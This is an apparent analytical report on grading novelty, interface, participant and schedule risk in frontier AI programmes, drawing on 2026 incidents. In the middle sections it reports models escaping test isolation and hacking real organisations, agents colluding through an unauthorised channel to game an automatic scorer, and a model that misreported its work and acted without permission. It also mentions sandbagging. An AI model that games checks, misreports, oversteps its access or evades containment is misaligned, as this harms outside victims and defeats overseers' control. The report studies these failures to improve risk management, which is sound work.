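| How much of the run's computing would the developer spend before a failure showed? | Under 10% | 10% to under 50% | 50% or more |
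| What would undo the failure? | Restoring a saved copy, with a week's training or less to repeat | Repeating more than a week's training | Nothing the developer can do |

The assessor should also name the new elements. If two go into the same run and it fails, the engineers may not know which one to remove.

Three invented plans show whether the questions separate runs that would all be "high" on a single novelty row:

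| Planned run | New elements | Distance | When failure shows | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established methods with 7.5 times the computing | Low | Medium | Low | Low |
| A new training method, with a distance of 750 | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Live internet access during training, for the first time | Medium | High | Medium | High |

The plan with established methods can go ahead if engineers watch the early results and save copies of the model often. The new training method needs a medium-sized trial and a test that would reveal failure before the end of the run. With live internet access, the model could affect outside systems in ways the developer can't reverse, so the developer should withhold that access until the model has trained safely in a closed copy of the environment.

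Engineers at the aircraft-engine maker Rolls-Royce have long matched responses to types of risk in this way. The slides *Certainty, Risk and Gambling in the Development of Complex Systems* (Pickard, Nolan and Beasley, 2010) recommend prototypes for complex functions, and a joint team or a search for precedents in other fields for novel ones. They attribute only 13 per cent of the uncertainty in the company's projects to complete surprises, 30 per cent to things staff had known but forgotten, 29 per cent to known risks and 28 per cent to failures to carry out what staff knew. The slides don't explain how the company measured these shares, and surprises may be more common in frontier AI. Still, the figures suggest that asking the engineers and reading the records of old runs would uncover many problems.

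Pickard and colleagues also show why the timing of a failure should have its own row. On their scale, an error that takes one unit of work to fix during a design review takes 200 once the engine is in service. In two software projects, late detection raised the total cost of errors to more than two and a half times what it would have been had staff found each one at the right stage.

The proposed questions have weaknesses too. Total computation may be the wrong measure of distance for some failures. Network faults, for instance, may depend more on the number of chips than on the length of the run, and the number of chips rose fivefold in the example. Assessors may also disagree about when a modified method becomes a new one. Because the three plans are invented, they can show that the grades differ but not that a high grade predicts trouble.

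### When a model does less than planned, or more

A new training method can fall short and leave the developer with an expensive model that few customers want, which is mainly a technical risk. It can also produce abilities that nobody planned, which is mainly a safety risk. Readiness levels help only with shortfalls. GAO defines critical technologies as those that a system needs to meet its requirements. No developer requires a writing assistant to be able to break into computer networks, so a list of its critical technologies would never include that ability.

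An excess may also appear after training. Ziosi and colleagues point out that what a frontier model can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the other systems around it. A model can therefore pass its tests in March and do something more dangerous in June because a customer has connected it to better software.

Even a lower score than expected needs checking, because training may have failed, the test may have been faulty or the model may be able to do more than it showed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes tests for "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs below its ability during an evaluation.

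The developer can prepare for both errors by writing down the range of scores it expects before the run. Suppose it expects the model to solve 40 to 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test. If the model solves only 25 per cent, staff should check the training and the test. If it solves 80 per cent, they should hold back internal access and repeat the other tests for dangerous abilities, because they chose the safeguards for a weaker model.

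The width of the range is a measure of novelty. If the engineers can't narrow it further than 10 to 90 per cent, they know little about what the run will produce. It would then be prudent to budget for a result near the bottom of the range and prepare safeguards for one near the top.

### Anchors that expire

Anchors for novelty describe what has worked so far, so they become outdated as technology improves. In aerospace this may take many years, but in frontier AI it can take months.

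The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a frontier model was 0.50 per cent. In September, the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up for like-for-like comparisons. If a developer had written an anchor in March that defined any score above 10 per cent as exceptional, it would have been useless within six months.

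Scores also depend on the set-up. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with supporting software that included features designed by OpenAI. The same model would therefore have met an anchor of "90 per cent or more" in one set-up but not in the other.

An anchor may be set higher than existing tests can measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In May 2026, it called results above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so an anchor set at 40 hours would have been impossible to check.

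Forecasts of the rate of change can also go out of date. Liu and colleagues give rapid progress as a reason for updating their risk assessment, but in February 2026 they cited METR's earlier estimate that task length was doubling about every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published a month earlier, had put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. An anchor that would last a year at the slower rate would last about five months at the faster one.

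Each anchor should carry a date, the test version and set-up, and an event that triggers a review, such as any model reaching the top level. Extrapolation distance goes out of date more slowly because the assessor measures it from the developer's latest success. But if a developer doubled its compute five times in a row, each step would be rated "low", although together they multiply compute by 32. This is reasonable for technical risk, since each success is evidence that the method still works. For safety risk, it has the same fault as measuring marginal risk against a moving baseline, so safety ratings also need fixed anchors.

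### Why a novelty grade is not a probability

A readiness level describes where a technology is now, but not how hard the next step will be. GAO's guide mentions a supplementary method in which assessors estimate what work remains, what it will cost, how long it will take and how likely it is to fail. To estimate the probability of failure, they need evidence beyond the readiness level itself.

Cost analysts can sometimes get that evidence from past programmes. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (Metcalf, Schendt and Vera, 2022) combines historical readiness data with a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a schedule many times with randomly varied durations to produce a range of possible finish dates. This method works only if there are enough past programmes and they are similar enough to the new one.

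A frontier developer has few past runs from which to estimate a failure rate. Suppose it has completed five without a failure. If each run had a 45 per cent chance of failing, five successes in a row would still happen about one time in twenty, because 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Five successes are therefore too few to rule out with confidence a failure rate of nearly one half, even if all five runs were alike. A sixth run with a new training method differs from all of them, so the record is even weaker evidence of its chance of failing.

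## Rating interfaces and key participants

An assessor can rate interfaces by treating the participants in a programme as its parts and the interfaces as the links between them. Among n participants there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs. A developer, a chip supplier and a cloud company form three pairs. If five more organisations join, the eight form 28. The number of participants has less than trebled, but the number of possible links has risen more than ninefold. The Hanford table did not reflect this growth, because three participants and eight received the same grade.

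Few programmes use every possible link. If a developer deals with seven outside organisations that never deal with one another, the programme has only seven of the 28 possible interfaces. The assessor should therefore list the links that actually exist, including unplanned ones, such as when two suppliers rent space in the same data centre.

### What a count leaves out

Even an accurate count gives all links equal weight, though some are much tighter than others. A developer with three months' stock of spare chips can tolerate a late delivery, but a training run on a cloud company's machines stops as soon as the machines do.

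A count of links also doesn't show who is responsible for checking them. Each side may assume that the other does, and the count is the same whether an engineer tests a link every morning or nobody has ever tested it.

The most serious omission is the possibility that one failure disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a developer has three safeguards, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, of cases. But suppose one settings file controls all three, with a 2 per cent chance of a mistake that switches them off. The chance of a joint failure rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent, about 21 times as high. A fourth safeguard that used the same file would barely reduce this chance.

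An assessor can cover these gaps with three questions about each interface. The levels below are proposals, and an unknown answer counts as high.

| Question | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often does a named person test that the interface works as agreed? | Before every use | Less often | Never |
| When would the developer learn of a failure? | In time to prevent any loss | In time to prevent part of the loss | After the loss |
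| How many other safeguards would still work? | Two or more | One | None |

### Tracing interactions

These questions still look at one interface at a time. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which engineers use in aviation, rail and car making, instead follows commands and feedback through a whole system. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

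1. The analysts list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable. They also list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives orders to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each order, they ask how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, wrong, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
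4. They write loss scenarios that explain how each unsafe order could come about.

Suppose a developer lends a model to an outside evaluator, and one of the orders is to disconnect the test environment from the internet. Perhaps nobody gives the order. Someone may close one connection but miss another, or close it only after the test has started. The connection may also reopen when an engineer rebuilds the environment. In the fourth stage, the analysts might find that each company believes the other is responsible for the order. Rating the interface "medium" would leave out both these failures and their cause.

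The method takes time, but not necessarily a lot. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. Google claims that fixing the defects the engineers found "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", but it made this estimate after the incidents, and the service was not a frontier model.

Ziosi and colleagues note that system-safety methods remain rare in frontier AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fuller attempts to apply them. It models a generic developer from public documents and examines how that developer might lose control of an AI agent that writes code for its staff. It uses STPA and two related methods, one for finding gaps in a planned control structure and one for finding problems that arise from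 ordinary variation in daily work.

The search for gaps found four duties that published policies describe without naming anyone to carry them out: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, ordering a pause or restriction, and reporting incidents. The policies name someone who can expand a model's deployment before an audit, but nobody who can reduce it. Carlucci and colleagues note that the companies may have assigned these duties internally.

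STPA drew attention to delays. Even if no component has failed, a safety team might correctly decide to shut down an agent but do so too late, because the decision needs several approvals or the warning is waiting in a queue. The study of daily work found a shared weakness like the settings file above. A single policy function sets the rules for the programmers, the agent, the reviewers of its code and the monitoring system. If that function gradually grants more exceptions and removes alerts that have never caught anything, all four become weaker together.

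Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank these hazards by likelihood or severity. They argue that such estimates would give a false impression of quantitative grounding without operating data. They also accept that other analysts would draw a different control structure from the same documents. STPA can therefore supply scenarios for people with access to the developer's records to grade, but it can't replace a grade.

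Another limitation is where the analysts draw the system's boundary. In discussing the accident model behind STPA, *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that an analysis is valid only within its frame, and that a more detailed frame makes it easier to mistake a pass for safety. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the developer's own organisation, which suited their question but left out the firms that test models on the developer's behalf. When their paper appeared in June 2026, models under test at one of those firms had already broken into real companies, and the developers had not yet noticed.

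### The 2026 incidents

To test how well a model can hack, developers ask it to attack fictional targets in a closed environment. In 2026, models from four developers reached real systems during these tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the best-documented case. It reports that in July, several models running in OpenAI's own environment with reduced safeguards got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident mainly involved an internal research model.

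OpenAI had misjudged two boundaries, one between the test environment and the internet and the other between the agents. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate closed environments used a channel that nobody had authorised. A plan of the test would have shown no interfaces between agents, but one shared channel was enough to connect them all. The formula n(n − 1)/2 gives about 719,000 possible pairs.

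OpenAI concluded that alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its developer intends, had failed as much as security had. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI also found the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. An outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, focused on the agents' conduct. It found that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat throughout the evaluation, and then worked together for days to get the automatic scorer to accept the results.

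OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, an AI security firm, provided the test environments. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither company knew of the fault until the review in late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything.

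On 30 July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed both. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic also admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties. It was still planning an independent review by METR.

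Griffin and Metz report a smaller case in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, in which Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into one outside service during a test with Irregular. Meta learned of the breach from Irregular, attributed it to a misconfiguration by Irregular, and promised a full retrospective. OpenAI also disclosed a case involving Irregular, separate from the one at Hugging Face. Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that the fictional target had the same name as a real website and that the model attacked the real one.

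Google was the last of the four developers to confirm a breach, saying in September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular then described the breaches at all four developers as one issue, which it said it had raised with the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says that it was the one to notify Irregular.

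Constantin argues that four developers losing control of four models would raise concerns about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured environment raises concerns about supplier management. That argument accounts for how the models got out, but it explains less about what they did next. Anthropic's oldest model recognised that it was attacking a real system and carried on, while its newest one stopped. The models behaved differently with the same open connection, though Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents.

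Because the Irregular cases share a cause, an assessor should count them as one event rather than four when estimating how often such environments fail. The estimate of consequences should still include every victim: three for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta, which makes eight, or fewer if the same organisation appears twice. Each developer, looking only at its own programme, would have seen one link to one evaluator. Someone has to compare the four programmes to see the common dependence, and a regulator or the supplier can do that more easily than a competitor.

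### Would a rating have flagged them?

A simple count would not have flagged the Irregular environment. A single evaluator without a substitute rates "medium" on the participants row proposed earlier. Anthropic had been running cybersecurity evaluations since February 2025 and often used outside partners, so an assessor using the Hanford table might have considered the interface mature and rated its risk low.

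A likelihood estimate could also have been misleadingly low. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, which would fall in the lowest band of the data-centre matrix. That is the chance for a single run, and the programme had more than a hundred thousand. The runs also shared a configuration, so they were not independent trials.

The three interface questions work better, because an honest assessor would have given at least two high grades. Anthropic says that carefully validating every internet route could have helped, so the answer to the question about testing was probably not "before every use". The company learned of the fault months after the first loss. It had also deliberately switched off the safeguards it puts on released models to measure what the models could do without them, which left little protection besides the configuration itself.

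For the Hugging Face incident, the question about other safeguards is more revealing than the one about testing before every use. The models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability, so a test might have found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, which means they were missing where the company ran its most capable model with reduced safeguards.

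The date of the rating also matters. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A rating made in April could not have taken those signs into account. A rule requiring a new rating after any such sign would have prompted one before July.

This analysis benefits from hindsight. The three questions are in the table because the incidents showed that they matter, and the internet connection example in the account of STPA was chosen for the same reason. Someone who knows which boundary failed will find it hard to imagine rating it low. A fairer test would give raters who don't know the outcome only documents from before April 2026, and have them rate the evaluator along with twenty other interfaces. The questions would have some value if they rated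 the evaluator high and most of the others low. If they rated fifteen of the twenty-one high, a high rating for the evaluator would not have stood out as a warning.

Many grades will probably be high. When Anthropic later checked its internal evaluations, it found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a breach of outside systems. A rating that flagged each one would have correctly identified a weakness but overstated the harm.

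Early signs can also draw attention to the wrong risk. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) describes how, in April, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to its Mythos model through a supplier's environment. Although this looks like a warning about suppliers after July, at the time it was a warning about intruders, and the natural response was to tighten log-ins, which would not have closed an outbound connection.

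Better isolation would not have covered every case either. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so protection had to come from clear limits on what the model could do and from someone watching it.

A high grade is still useful despite many false alarms if responding to it takes little effort. For example, an engineer can take a few minutes before a test to try to reach an outside website from inside the environment. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the runs live. It also wants limits phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies if a mistake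 by the other company makes such a claim false.

### Rating a participant

An interface can fail because of a weakness in the organisation at the other end, so the participants need ratings too. The earlier row counted only organisations without a substitute, but a fuller assessment covers five qualities of each participant.

| Quality | What to ask | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Has it done this task before, on a comparable system? | Past results that someone else has checked |
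| Capacity | Does it have the people and machines for the planned dates? | Named staff, and its other commitments in the same weeks |
| Independence | Who pays it, sets its questions and approves its report? | The contract, and any financial or personal ties |
| Incentives | What does it gain or lose if it gives an unwelcome answer? | Its share of revenue from this developer, and who pays for its mistakes |
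| Replaceability | How long would a substitute need to take over? | A standby contract, or a trial handover |

Irregular shows how hard these qualities are to judge from outside. Griffin and Metz report that the firm was founded in 2023, raised $80 million in 2025 and has said that it earns millions of dollars a year. Four of the largest developers used it, but if each was reassured by the others' choice, four customers are little better evidence of competence than one. A young firm with several very large clients may also be short of capacity, which is a reason to ask about its staff but doesn't show that a shortage caused the fault.

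Like any evaluator that developers pay, the firm had a reason to be lenient, but also a strong reason to avoid mistakes that would embarrass its clients. The organisations that the models broke into had no contract with anyone involved, so they could not demand better checks.

An organisation can be independent in some respects but not others. METR and Redwood don't develop frontier models, and they published a detailed account of an embarrassing incident. But OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. It adds that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the investigators' conclusions.

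OpenAI says the behaviour emerged in May, so the period it chose left out the origin of the problem. The investigators' findings may still be correct, but they don't fully explain why the behaviour occurred. METR has since called for investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would work.

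An assessor should avoid averaging the five qualities. If an evaluator is low risk on four of them and high risk on independence, the average is 1.4 on a scale where low is 1 and high is 3. That rounds to "low", even though the developer could have written the evaluator's conclusions. It is better to look at the qualities that the decision depends on. A test result that supports a release depends on competence and independence, while a delivery date depends on capacity and replaceability.

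### Scorecards of developers

The developer is the most influential participant in a frontier AI programme, and two non-profit organisations publish ratings of developers. One is SaferAI, whose assessment of twelve safety policies was mentioned earlier. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives scores from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

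Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational, and a developer that matched the best policy in the group on every criterion would score 51 per cent, so the scores are not comparable to school marks. They also go out of date. Anthropic's 34 per cent is for a May 2025 policy that the company replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI had updated its ratings by July 2026.

The other scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which gives letter grades to nine companies. Seven experts judged the evidence, and each chose how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute then averaged their grades. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

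OpenAI averaged 2.28 and Google DeepMind averaged 2.01, and both received a C. If the institute's scale continues in its usual steps, a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI was 0.02 below the higher grade and 0.27 above Google DeepMind. The institute keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the experts agreed.

### Reworking one entry

The Future of Life Institute has also published a table of scores for five developers, with weights, on criteria almost identical to SaferAI's. One entry gives Anthropic 7 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, which is the most risk that a developer is willing to accept. The figure starts with three judgements:

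- 25 per cent for defining the tolerance at least in words
- 0 per cent for defining it partly in numbers
- 0 per cent for defining it fully in numbers

The average is 25/3, or 8.3, which appears in the table as 8. It counts for 80 per cent of the entry. The other 20 per cent depends on how the developer arrived at its tolerance, for example by consulting the public or regulators, and Anthropic scored 0 on that. The entry is therefore 0.8 × 25/3 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.7, which appears as 7.

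Under SaferAI's scheme, a rater can choose only 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100, and the levels have descriptions such as "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed". The 7 per cent entry was calculated by applying a set of weights to one rating of 25. A rating of 10 would have produced 3 per cent, and a rating of 50 would have produced 13. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between 25 and 50 isn't always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree, so the evidence doesn't justify a figure of 7 over 6 or 8.

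One such choice matters less in a total built from many criteria. With the table's weights, raising the 25 to 50 adds 2.3 points to Anthropic's score for risk analysis and evaluation, and about 0.6 to its overall score. But Anthropic leads OpenAI in SaferAI's assessment by only one point, 34 to 33. If SaferAI uses the same weights, two changes of that size in OpenAI's favour would reverse the order. The first digit of an overall score is reasonably reliable, since it would take many such changes to turn Cohere's 8 into Anthropic's 34, but no decision should depend on the second digit.

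Errors in the same direction are a bigger danger. One researcher made the initial judgements in three of SaferAI's four dimensions, and others then reviewed them. If that researcher was too strict, every developer's score would be too low, although the ranking might still be correct. Scores also differ between versions. On risk analysis and evaluation, Meta is first in the institute's table with 36 per cent, and xAI has 31 per cent. Stelling and colleagues put OpenAI first with 28 per cent and give xAI 21 per cent. The policies, the judgements or both may have changed between versions.

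Ratings of developers raise the same questions about independence as ratings of evaluators. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write one of the policies it scored, that of the Emirati company G42, which came third. Readers who know this can check that score with particular care, because SaferAI publishes its reasons for every score.

### What a policy score says about conduct

SaferAI scores companies on what they promise in their policies. Stelling and colleagues warn that a developer may do more or less than it publishes, and that their method doesn't measure the quality of a promised process. A company could score well for setting a capability threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch any risks.

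xAI shows how wide the gap can be. It has the highest score for risk tolerance in the institute's table, 57 per cent, because its policy comes closest to stating a tolerance in numbers. Yet Stelling and colleagues report that it released its Grok 4 model without the document of test results that the policy had promised. The institute's 2026 index, which looks beyond published policy, gave xAI an F and found no procedure that linked its thresholds to decisions about release.

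Looking at more kinds of evidence reduces the problem but does not remove it. The institute relies mostly on public information and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades predate the disclosures about the tests. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment that month, partly for its varied work with outside testers. Outside testing deserves credit, but every tester adds another interface, and none of the six indicators in that domain covers whether the tests are safely contained.

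A policy score is most useful as a measure of what outsiders can hold a developer to. In California, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework. A promise to "consider" a pause is hard to violate, and Stelling and colleagues give lower scores for such wording. An organisation deciding whether to rely on a developer can choose two or three high-scoring promises that matter to its decision and ask for evidence that the developer kept them for its last release.

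## Rating schedule risk

A developer that keeps a promise to stop when tests go badly will sometimes miss a deadline. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI halted training twice and dropped a model it had planned to release. A manager who rated schedule risk in the usual way would have counted all three decisions as losses.

### Grading by milestones

To grade schedule risk, an assessor needs to know how long the work will take, what constrains its dates, whether the people and machines are committed, and how much spare time, or "float", is left. Float is how long a task can slip before it delays something else. The Hanford table covered the first three but not float, and its duration anchors had a gap.

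*Project Risk Management* (Kingston and Howard, 2017) uses float and missed milestones to rate schedule impact instead. It is a short guide written for the UK's Science and Technology Facilities Council, which funds and runs large research facilities. Its sample scale has five levels, condensed here.

| Level | Effect on the schedule |
|---|---|
| 1: very low | An activity runs late, but the task it belongs to does not |
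| 2: low | The task runs late, but the project meets its interim milestones |
| 3: moderate | The project misses an interim milestone, but no key or customer milestone |
| 4: high | A key or customer milestone has no float left |
| 5: very high | The project misses a key or customer milestone |

The assessor multiplies this level by a likelihood level, which runs from 1 for a chance below 20 per cent to 5 for a chance of 80 per cent or more.

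Milestones are a sensible basis for a grade because a late task often does no harm. If a task has 100 days of float and slips by 60, the release date doesn't move. But the scale ignores how long a delay lasts. Missing a customer's date by one day and missing it by a year both rate 5. The Department of Defense's sample scale handles this better because it has a separate level for delays of more than six months.

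The grade also depends on which dates the managers call "key". A team that relabels a key milestone as an interim one can lower the impact rating for missing it from 5 to 3 without changing the plan. The sample criteria don't cover committed resources, so an assessor has to allow for them when choosing the likelihood.

A short note beside the grade can supply most of the information the grade leaves out. For an external test of a model, the note might read "There is a 30 per cent chance that the report will be late, probably by three weeks. The schedule has one week of float, the release depends on the report, and the evaluator hasn't named its staff yet."

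### Three tasks that each look safe

A schedule grade usually describes one task, but a release may have to wait for several. Suppose a developer must finish three tasks in parallel before releasing a model: the last stage of training, an outside evaluation and a new set of safeguards. Each has an 80 per cent chance of finishing by day 70. A 20 per cent chance of lateness falls in the lowest level of the Department of Defense's scale, "Not Likely", so an assessor would probably grade each task low risk.

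If the tasks are independent, the chance that all three finish on time is 0.8³, or about 51 per cent. The chance of a late release is therefore about 49 per cent, which is level 3 on the same scale. With ten such tasks, the chance that all finish on time falls to about 11 per cent. For three tasks to have an 80 per cent chance of all finishing on time, each would need a chance of about 93 per cent.

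Time saved on one task doesn't make up for time lost on another. If two tasks finish ten days early and the third finishes five days late, the release is five days late.

The 51 per cent figure depends on delays to the three tasks being independent, but tasks in an AI programme often share chips, staff or software. If the same faults delay all three tasks, the chance of finishing on time is 80 per cent. If no two tasks are late in the same programme, it is 40 per cent, because the three 20 per cent chances of delay add up to 60 per cent. An assessor who has only the three grades can't tell which case applies.

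### From a grade to a range of dates

A Monte Carlo simulation can estimate both the chance of a delay and its likely size. The planner first gives each task a three-point estimate, which consists of a best, a most likely and a worst duration. Suppose these are 40, 50 and 90 days for each of the three tasks. In each of thousands of runs, the computer draws a duration for each task from a triangular distribution with those points, and the longest duration sets the release date. Kingston and Howard recommend considering the technique for larger or more complex projects.

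| Release promised for | Chance that all three tasks are finished |
|---|---|
| Day 50 | Under 1% |
| Day 60 | 17% |
| Day 70 | 51% |
| Day 78 | 80% |
| Day 82 | 91% |

If a planner promised day 50 because that is the most likely duration of every task, the release would almost always be late. If the planner promised day 70, it would be late about half the time, by an average of seven days when it was late. A manager can use these figures to decide whether to promise a date eight days later.

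Dependence also matters in a simulation, because treating tasks as independent when they tend to run late together gives too narrow a range. If the same three tasks ran one after another, they would take 180 days on average. The standard deviation would be 19 days if they were independent and 32 days if they always ran late together.

NASA extends the method to cost. Its joint cost and schedule confidence level is the chance that a project finishes within both its budget and its planned time, and the agency generally aims for 70 per cent on large projects. Suppose 780 of 1,000 simulated programmes finish on time, 760 stay within budget and 700 do both, giving a joint confidence level of 70 per cent. Multiplying the separate chances would give only 59 per cent, which is too low because late programmes also tend to be expensive. A developer that rents its chips by the day would see the same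 link between delay and cost.

All these results depend on people's estimates, which tend to be optimistic. In 1994, the psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 55. A simulation based on those estimates would have produced a range that ended before the average student finished.

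Comparing past forecasts with results is the obvious check, but it takes many projects. Suppose an organisation sets ten dates at 70 per cent confidence each and meets only four. Even if every forecast were sound and the projects were independent, it would meet four or fewer about one time in twenty.

Reference-class forecasting avoids some of the optimism by starting from finished projects. The planner picks a group of similar projects, lists how far each one overran, and adds enough time to the new plan to cover the desired share of them. If five past training runs overran by 5, 10, 20, 30 and 80 per cent, adding 30 per cent to a 60-day plan gives 78 days, and the same margin would have covered four of the five past runs. Past overruns include delays from problems nobody foresaw, which a list of tasks leaves out.

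However, the method is only as reliable as the group of past runs it uses, and five runs are very few. Even if the new run were just like the old ones, it would have a one in six chance of overrunning by more than the worst of them.

### Why outsiders lack a record

Only a few companies train frontier models, and their latest runs are often unlike their earlier ones. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), GPT-6 Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. OpenAI therefore had no past run of that size to compare it with.

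Outsiders seldom see planned dates either. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that the timing of the release was unclear. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, but outsiders cannot calculate how late it was without the original date. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but does not say how far they delayed any release.

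The delays that companies do announce may also be unrepresentative, because a developer has more reason to publicise a pause that makes it look careful than a training run that failed. A developer can forecast from its own unpublished records of the date promised at the start of each run, every later change to that date, and the reason for each change. An outside assessor can ask to see these records.

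### The delays of 2026

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face incident in July. For two weeks, the company stopped some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations were continuing on 18 August, while the largest planned runs remained on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September.

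The "two weeks" figure is therefore the length of one pause in one kind of work. An assessor would need different figures for the largest run, the small experiments and the release of Astra.

The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It lasted 11 days and covered both reinforcement learning and the company's internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its test environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI reported fixing before training resumed on 1 October. On a milestone scale, the 11 days are only lost time, even though the pause left fewer ways for a model to escape.

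*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had been planning to launch the model in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. The newspaper's report is quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to train later models from the same base.

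The size of this delay depends on what counts as the milestone. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. But it released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If the milestone was "the next Astra model", the delay was between 17 and 47 days, depending on which day in October the release was planned for.

Other developers have also delayed work. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on alignment and security. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

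These delays are a weak basis for predicting the next one. OpenAI's August pause and much of the security work that followed came from one incident, so they count as a single event. The breaches in Irregular's test environments also count as one. But it would be too optimistic to ignore the OpenAI event because the company has since changed its safeguards.

### Engineering delays and safety delays

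An assessor can tell a safety delay from an engineering delay by asking whether the developer could have kept the date by accepting weaker safeguards or less evidence of safety. If a network fault stops the chips from working together, accepting either would not help, so the delay is an engineering one. OpenAI could have carried on training in the old environments after the Hugging Face incident, so the August pause was a safety delay, even though engineers spent it rebuilding systems.

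GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI could have released it, so the decision not to counts as a safety delay, but a model that misreports its own work has also failed as a product. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. The assessor should record both reasons, since a team planning the next model needs to know that the training method fell short.

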